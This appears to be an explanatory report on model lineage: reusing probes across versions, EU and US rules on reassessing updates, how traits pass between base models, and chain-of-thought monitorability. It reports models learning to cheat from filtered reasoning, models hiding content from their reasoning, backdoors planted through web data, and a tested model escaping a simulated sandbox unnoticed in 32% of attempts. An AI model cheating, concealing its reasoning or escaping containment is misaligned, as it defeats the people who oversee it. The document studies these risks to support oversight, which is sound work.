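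Two recent papers make individual neurons more plausible as reference points for comparing model versions. Researchers long considered neurons unsuitable because each seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Cammarata (2026) disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) likewise finds that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. Post-training could still change a neuron's job, so someone would have to record the jobs in a base model and check how many stay the same after SFT and RL. A separately pretrained base would need a new list in any case.

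### How to recheck an old probe

Before reusing a probe on a new version of a model, the developer should check that the two versions share a base and a vocabulary. If they don't, the developer should train a new probe. If they do, the developer should retest the old probe on the old version, using prompts from sources not used in its training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) follows this order with probes for truth. It keeps only the layers where a probe reaches an AUC of at least 0.95 on its training data, checks that the probes work across different kinds of statement, and only then applies them to fine-tuned models. The developer should also run the same test on a classifier that uses only the text, to measure how much the probe adds.

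The developer then runs the old probe, unchanged, on the new version, with the same prompts, layer and token positions. It also trains a fresh probe on the new version for comparison:

| Old probe on the new version | Fresh probe on the new version | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | About as accurate | The direction has survived | Keep the probe and reset its threshold |
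| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information is still there but has moved | Use the fresh probe |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The information has left this layer or is no longer in a simple form | Search other layers and positions |

To reset the alarm's threshold, the developer needs recent examples of ordinary use, because the alarm may score the old test prompts quite differently from ordinary use. With 1,000 harmless examples, an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The developer also needs new harmful examples to measure how many the alarm catches at the new threshold.

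Even if a probe is accurate on the new version, its scores still have to be compared with that version's behaviour. The developer can check whether high scores go with the behaviour the probe is supposed to predict, such as refusing or lying, and whether adding or removing the probe's direction changes that behaviour as it did in the old version. If the scores are still accurate but the behaviour no longer follows them, the probe can still describe the model's input, but the developer shouldn't use it to predict what the model will do.

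## When a new version must be tested again

Developers must reassess a model or publish their findings for some releases. Under European Union rules, versions post-trained from one base over many years can legally count as a single model, although some updates require a new assessment. In California and New York, the requirements depend on whether a release is new or "substantially modified", and developers are largely left to decide what "substantially modified" means.

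### One model per pretraining run

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", which builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model.

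Under this definition, DeepSeek's V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 are one model, and V4-Flash and V4-Pro are two more. But the Commission doesn't specify how much extra pretraining counts as a second large run. A developer could add far more text than DeepSeek did between V3 and V3.2 and still call the result an update.

The definition also depends only on the weights. If a developer trains a new base but reuses the old example answers and reward signals, the result is legally a new model, even though it may still have the old model's habits, such as the goblins.

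A provider still has to reassess a model that stays legally the same. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) falls into this category. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's lifecycle. If a model starts below the threshold, its provider has to keep counting the operations used to train it, because later training can take the total over the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks.

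The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties in full, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Read literally, the two rules together would give a later release on an old base the 2027 deadline. GPT-5 might qualify, because it came out a few days after the cutoff but probably shares a base with GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. The Commission might well reject that literal reading.

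### When someone else changes the model

Different rules apply when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

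According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this threshold never applies to the original provider. If the base model for Composer 1.5 came from another company, Cursor's post-training went well past the threshold, and Cursor would probably count as the provider of a new model. OpenAI could post-train one of its own base models just as heavily without the result counting as a new model.

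Computation is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed what open models could do with far less than a third of the original computation. An institution that does this could still become a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. But the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, and reassures developers in its FAQ that most fine-tuning falls below it.

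### What the Code of Practice asks for after an update

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to fully assess a model with systemic risk before first putting it on the market. Since the Commission treats later releases on the same base as the same model, this pre-market requirement applies only once per base.

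For later releases, the company must also repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the update. It must report again every six months on its most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

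The company has fewer duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must establish this separately for each risk, so an update might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. There are three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
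- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators. The company can also stop giving such evaluators free access after release, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can stop making the six-monthly reports. It still has to justify to the EU's AI Office its judgement that the model qualifies.

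The second condition excludes most ordinary upgrades, because developers usually release new versions to get higher scores. The lighter duties suit a smaller, cheaper version or a safety fix much better than a long RL run that improves both programming and hacking.

The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also be the reference, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new release with an older model that nobody had assessed to the Code's standard.

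If the company discovers a dangerous fault in the reference model's base, a newer model built on that base probably has the fault too. Under the Code, the company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Other provisions should make it act sooner, because the discovery would also undermine its argument that the newer model is safe.

### California and New York

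California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or RL that the developer applies to an earlier model. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

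The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. A company could set a high threshold and lawfully release many updates without a report, though the public could see the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act will use the same test and count computation in the same way. The state legislature passed the act in June 2025, but an amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, later replaced its text. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the official text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General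 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register.

New York will require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the question of substantial modification, while California requires them only to describe their approach. A large developer that breaks its own framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties encourage companies to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

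### How companies have drawn the line

These laws give legal weight to thresholds that companies had already set for themselves. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for better training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

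Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It came out in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Anthropic tested it anyway and published the results as an addendum to the earlier system card.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and published some of its safety scores a month later. OpenAI's framework at the time covered incremental updates if they brought unexpectedly large gains in ability. Under SB 53, OpenAI's reason for omitting the system card would no longer be enough, because whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on the computation used to train it, not on whether a stronger model exists.

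In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are examples of past triggers rather than current rules.

### An imagined line of releases

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code trains base A with 7 × 10²⁵ operations. It then stacks three RL runs of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations each, releasing a new version every two months, and finally trains a separate base, B:

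| Release | Total operations | EU, under the Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 10²⁵ | New model: full assessment first | No report |
| A1 | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | Same model: full assessment first if the change undermines the safety argument | No report |
| A2 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | As for A1 | No report |
| A3 | 10.6 × 10²⁵ | As for A1, and the six-monthly report falls due | New frontier model: report |
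| B | 20 × 10²⁵ | New model: full assessment first | New frontier model: report |

A3 needs a report in California because it is the first version to pass 10²⁶ operations, even though its RL run was no larger than the previous two. If the developer had instead started each RL run from base A, each version would total 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations and none would need a report. A3 could still train on answers from A1 and A2 and learn much of what they had learned. SB 53 is unclear on whether the computation used to generate those answers counts toward A3's total.

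If A had started above 10²⁶ operations, it would have needed a report itself. Each update would then have needed one only if it was a substantial modification under the developer's own framework.

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, computation alone would probably not have triggered a full assessment of A3. A3 has used only 1.5 times as much computation as A, so better methods would have to make up the rest of the required fourfold increase. But the six-month limit would have passed by then.

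### How small updates add up

Whether a rule catches a gradual change depends mostly on which earlier version the developer compares the new one with. Suppose A completes 50% of 200 hacking tasks, and each update adds four points, so that A3 completes 62%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

or five points. Each update's gain is less than one standard error, so the developer could honestly report no clear change three times in a row. Compared directly with A, however, A3 has gained 12 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

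Anthropic's 2025 rule avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that had been fully assessed. The Code is less clear. If A1 gets the lighter treatment, it has skipped parts of the full assessment, so it arguably can't be the reference for A2. But Samwald and colleagues treat the lighter version as a reduced form of the full process, so a company might argue that A1 had completed it. The six-monthly report should catch some of the accumulated change, but it applies only to a company's most capable models and stops applying once a model is similarly safe for every risk. SB 53 sets no such deadline for models and requires only a yearly review of the developer's framework.

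The EU's threshold for outside modifiers, a third of the model's original computation, has a similar gap. If one company modifies a model using 20% of that amount, and a second company modifies the result using another 20%, together they have used 40%. Neither company has passed the threshold alone, so by that test neither becomes the provider of a new model.

### The case for lighter duties

Full assessments take time and skilled people. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. A developer with ten releases a year would need 200 business days, most of a working year, if one team tested them one after another. Outside evaluators are even scarcer. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. If outside evaluators had to give every minor update their full attention, they would have less time for the releases most likely to be dangerous.

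Delay can also cause harm when the update is a safety fix. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day, and 100 of them are dangerous because of a fault that the developer can now correct. A test lasting 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would let through another 2,800 dangerous answers. Now suppose the fix has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that causes 1,000 dangerous answers a day for two weeks before anyone notices. Releasing it at once would cause an average of

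0.05 × 1,000 × 14 = 700

dangerous answers, a quarter as many as waiting would.

A short test would do better than either the full test or no test. If two days of testing caught 80% of such new faults, the expected total would be 340 dangerous answers, with 200 during the test and 140 afterwards. The short test would still be best if a new fault caused ten times as many dangerous answers, with a total of 1,600 compared with 2,800 for the full test and 7,000 for no test. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out rare catastrophes, which could justify a longer wait.

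The Code allows this approach. A fix that only lowers the risk doesn't undermine the developer's earlier safety argument, so it needn't trigger a full assessment before release. A fix combined with a long RL run might require one, because the RL could make the model more capable. Developers therefore have a good reason to release safety fixes separately.

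## What a new base removes and what follows it

Replacing the base model discards everything stored only in the old weights. But the developer usually keeps the example answers, graders, practice tasks and written policy on how the model should behave, and any of these can reproduce the old model's behaviors in the new one.

| Source of a trait | Branch again from the old base | Stack on the last release | Pretrain a separate base |
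|---|---|---|---|
| Old base weights | Stays | Mostly stays | Goes, unless the pretraining text teaches it again |
| Weight changes from earlier post-training | Goes | Stays unless later training overwrites it | Goes |
| Visible habits in reused examples | Returns | Persists | Returns |
| Hidden signals in text by older models | Can pass on | Can pass on | Usually weak |
| Reused graders and practice tasks | Returns | Persists or grows | Returns, perhaps at a different strength |
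| Written behaviour policy | Returns | Persists | Returns |

The exception in the first row matters for backdoors. If someone planted a backdoor in web pages that the developer collected, a new network trained on the same pages could learn it again. To remove it, the developer would have to find those pages as well as replace the weights. Retraining on the same pages would not by itself bring back a quirk that arose from the old network's random starting weights.

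Refreshing an old base through mid-training doesn't count as replacing it here.

### How old models reach a new base

Older models influence models built on a new base most directly through the text they wrote. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how companies probably produce much of this text. They run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and train later models on it.

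Although developers select this text for correct answers, it may carry tendencies as well as skills. In an experiment that Forethought cites, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks and kept only the attempts in which it hadn't cheated. They then trained another model on the reasoning from those attempts, leaving out the instruction to cheat. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat, probably because the first model kept considering it in its reasoning. Every example would have passed a filter that checked only outcomes. The tendency could presumably also reach a model with a different base, because it was in the meaning of the text.

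Distillation from an earlier checkpoint may carry even more over to the new base. In small experiments, on-policy distillation passed preferences between different bases, and DeepSeek used a similar method in the last stage of training V4. Teachers built on the new base pass on nothing from the old weights, though they may have learned from old examples. A finished model built on the old base could pass on much more, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to use one as a teacher because it could shorten the new base's post-training. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.5 partly on GPT-5.4 this way, but that is conjecture.

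New base models also learn about old models from the web, where people post transcripts of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and argue about how each behaves. Forethought suggests that a new Claude model could act on what people say about Claude, and that such text might have more influence than text about AI in general. It also thinks post-training removes most of the effect of the general text. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, however, most of the difference they created in pretraining survived SFT and DPO. They didn't test text about a named model, so its influence on commercial releases remains a conjecture.

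Company habits can preserve a behaviour even when the weights and the data do not. A written behaviour policy is an agreement between lawyers, engineers, executives and others, and reopening it takes time. The company has built its training pipeline around the policy, and the people who wrote it are attached to it. Customers resist change too. Forethought points out that OpenAI had trouble retiring GPT-4o because users liked its mannerisms, and that other companies' software may depend on a model refusing certain requests. A behaviour could survive several new bases because nobody decided to change it.

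Some of this persistence is desirable. If people know that the main models are politically impartial, a company that made its model partisan would be breaking a visible standard. Forethought worries more that rules written for today's models could end up governing much stronger ones, for instance if progress became so fast that overworked staff copied the old policy from each model to the next. It argues mostly from reasoning rather than measurement, and it expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change.

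Forethought proposes preparing alternatives early. A company could draft a different policy, build fine-tuning data, RL tasks and tests for it, and try them on a small internal model. It would be convenient to adopt the alternative when the company changes base models, because it has to repeat the post-training then anyway.

### Larger jumps in ability, and how releases can hide them

Replacing a base also has safety drawbacks. A better base can raise a model's abilities in many areas at once, and bases have recently been improving faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5 predict the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell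 by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The recent trend covers less than a year and few models, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A developer can spread the improvement from a new base model over several releases, and OpenAI may have done this with the GPT-5 series. On this reading, OpenAI first releases a new base with only a little RL, adds more RL in each of the next few versions, and then introduces another new base with just enough RL to outperform those versions.

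Suppose base A scores 100 on some index of ability before RL, and each round of RL adds 10 points. Three successive releases score 110, 120 and 130. Base B scores 125 before RL, so its first release, after one round, scores 135. Users see a gain of 5 points over the last release built on A. But A's first release scored 110 after the same amount of RL, so the new base adds 25 points. Two more rounds would take B to 155.

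The prices and knowledge cutoffs of the GPT-5 models fit this pattern, but the fit depends partly on GPT-5.2 having a new base, which is disputed. The releases might also look similar if OpenAI only wanted to publish something new as often as possible. Smaller steps give the public and outside testers more time to adjust, whatever the motive.

They can also hide a change in what produces the score. In the example, the release that scores 130 depends heavily on RL, and the one that scores 135 depends more on pretraining. Any property that comes mainly from pretraining could therefore change sharply while the overall score barely changes. Testing the first release on B also reveals little about how capable B could become with more post-training. Testers would learn more about later releases if they could test a heavily post-trained version of B before the company releases one.

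Keeping the old base would slow the growth of abilities but not stop it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open reasoning models whose bases predict text equally well. Their scores on an index compiled by Epoch AI rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov, who wrote the paper, measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models. Still, a developer who keeps a base for two years can't assume the models built on it have the same dangerous abilities as before.

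A new base also makes some of the developer's experience obsolete. Forethought notes that billions of interactions have revealed many of the cases where current behaviour policies go wrong. They also reveal failures specific to a particular set of weights. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would turn up about 100 times in a billion, but a test of 50,000 prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of catching it. The new base may not have the old one's rare failures, but it may have others that nobody has seen. Old probes and steering vectors also become unreliable when the developer would find them most useful.

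### Whether better bases are harder to monitor

A base with lower perplexity, meaning one that predicts text better, may need to write down less of its reasoning. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a network has to do the multiplication internally, because the text leaves no room for working. OpenAI's November 2026 study of monitorability found that models with lower-perplexity bases are better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the correlation with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish it for their own models. draganover also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its internal activity through the same layers several times. Looping would let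 the model reason more before it writes anything.

A model could also hide its reasoning by controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The models rarely complied, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

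In two families of open models, larger models had more control over their reasoning, though the increase levelled off. Longer reasoning and RL both reduced control. RL on mathematics cut the control score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model by more than a factor of ten. These results seem to favour keeping a small base and giving it more post-training.

But OpenAI's November study found that RL and model-written data can increase control. The two findings may be compatible, because the Olmo model practised only mathematics and was not rewarded for following instructions about style, whereas commercial RL often rewards following instructions. Fine-tuning can also teach the skill. When researchers trained models to obey one set of instructions about their reasoning, compliance with a largely different set rose by an average of five or six percentage points. The effect of post-training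 therefore seems to depend on what it rewards, and a developer can't count on more of it to keep control low.

The best evidence for keeping a smaller base comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI pretrained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, trained them all with RL on the same tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax". For example, if the small model used a fifth as much computation per token as the larger one but wrote eight times as many tokens, the tax would be 60%.

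In the same study, monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large RL runs and then changed little. This suggests that a developer can improve an old base with a lot of RL and still read its reasoning. But OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend. The advantage also comes from the model's size and from having to write out its reasoning, not from its age. A new base of the same size might do as well, unless better training had made it better at reasoning silently.

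The newest commercial models are becoming harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The newest model it tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed from the weakest simulated sandbox in 32% of the attempts it carried out. That rate is higher than for earlier models but lower than the 45% for Mythos 5.2, so the decline in monitorability isn't perfectly steady. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

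OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra gave similar results. According to the system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The article argues that OpenAI has no promising alternative to monitoring the chain of thought ready. These results can't be attributed entirely to new bases, because companies also changed their RL and data and haven't disclosed which of the models share a base.

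A developer who wants readable reasoning has to consider this before pretraining, when choosing the architecture. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using monitorability scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. A developer might use them to reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable. After pretraining, the developer could add the stage of post-training that Bakker and Anwar propose. This stage repaired damaged reasoning and also made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. But it only changes what a model writes, so it probably wouldn't stop a stronger base from reasoning silently.

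### What developers can do

Starting each release from a clean checkpoint removes the weight changes left by earlier post-training, including any that no test can detect. If the mid-training data includes text written by earlier models, the checkpoint should ideally come from before mid-training. Starting from a clean checkpoint doesn't remove a fault in the base itself, and it offers little protection if the developer then trains the new release on the previous one's answers.

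To trace training examples written by earlier releases, the developer needs a record of which model wrote each example and what that model was trained on. Suppose release 1 wrote 30% of the examples for release 2, and release 2 wrote half of those for release 3. If the record named only the model that wrote each example, release 1 would not appear in the record for release 3. If release 1 later turned out to have a hidden bias, the developer would miss the half of release 3's examples that came from a model trained on release 1's text. With a full record, the developer could find those examples but couldn't tell which of them carry the bias.

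The developer should also audit its rewards before the first RL run on a new base, so that an old error doesn't shape a new line of releases. Checking each grader's inputs would catch accidental access to the chain of thought. It wouldn't have caught the reward behind the goblins, where the problem was which answers scored highly. To find that kind of error, the developer can compare the scores of answers with and without a suspicious feature.

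Old checkpoints are worth keeping after a base has been retired, because they let the developer find out which route a trait took. The developer can train both the old and the new base twice, once with the old examples and rewards and once with corrected ones. Invented results for an unwanted habit might look like this:

| | Old examples and rewards | Corrected examples and rewards |
|---|---|---|
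| Old base | 8% of answers | 2% of answers |
| New base | 7% of answers | 1% of answers |

Here, correcting the post-training removes six percentage points and changing the base removes one, so the developer should concentrate on the examples and rewards. If the habit appeared in 8% of answers in the top left cell and 1% in each of the others, it would depend on having both the old base and the old post-training. A trait that passes between models through lists of numbers could produce this pattern. Varying the examples and the rewards separately would take eight runs instead of four, though short runs might be enough to detect a common habit.

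Disclosing lineage would help people outside the company. If a researcher found a backdoor in one release, customers and regulators could see which other products shared its base, including products that other companies sell under different names. A useful disclosure could be short. It would list the base, the dates of any refresh, the checkpoint from which post-training started, and the models that generated training text.

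Published perplexities would provide a partial check on whether two releases share a base. The same base should have the same perplexity on the same text, so different values would disprove a claim that the base had not changed. Equal values would be only weak evidence of a shared base, since separate bases can be equally good. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. A list of which releases share a base would probably reveal less to competitors.
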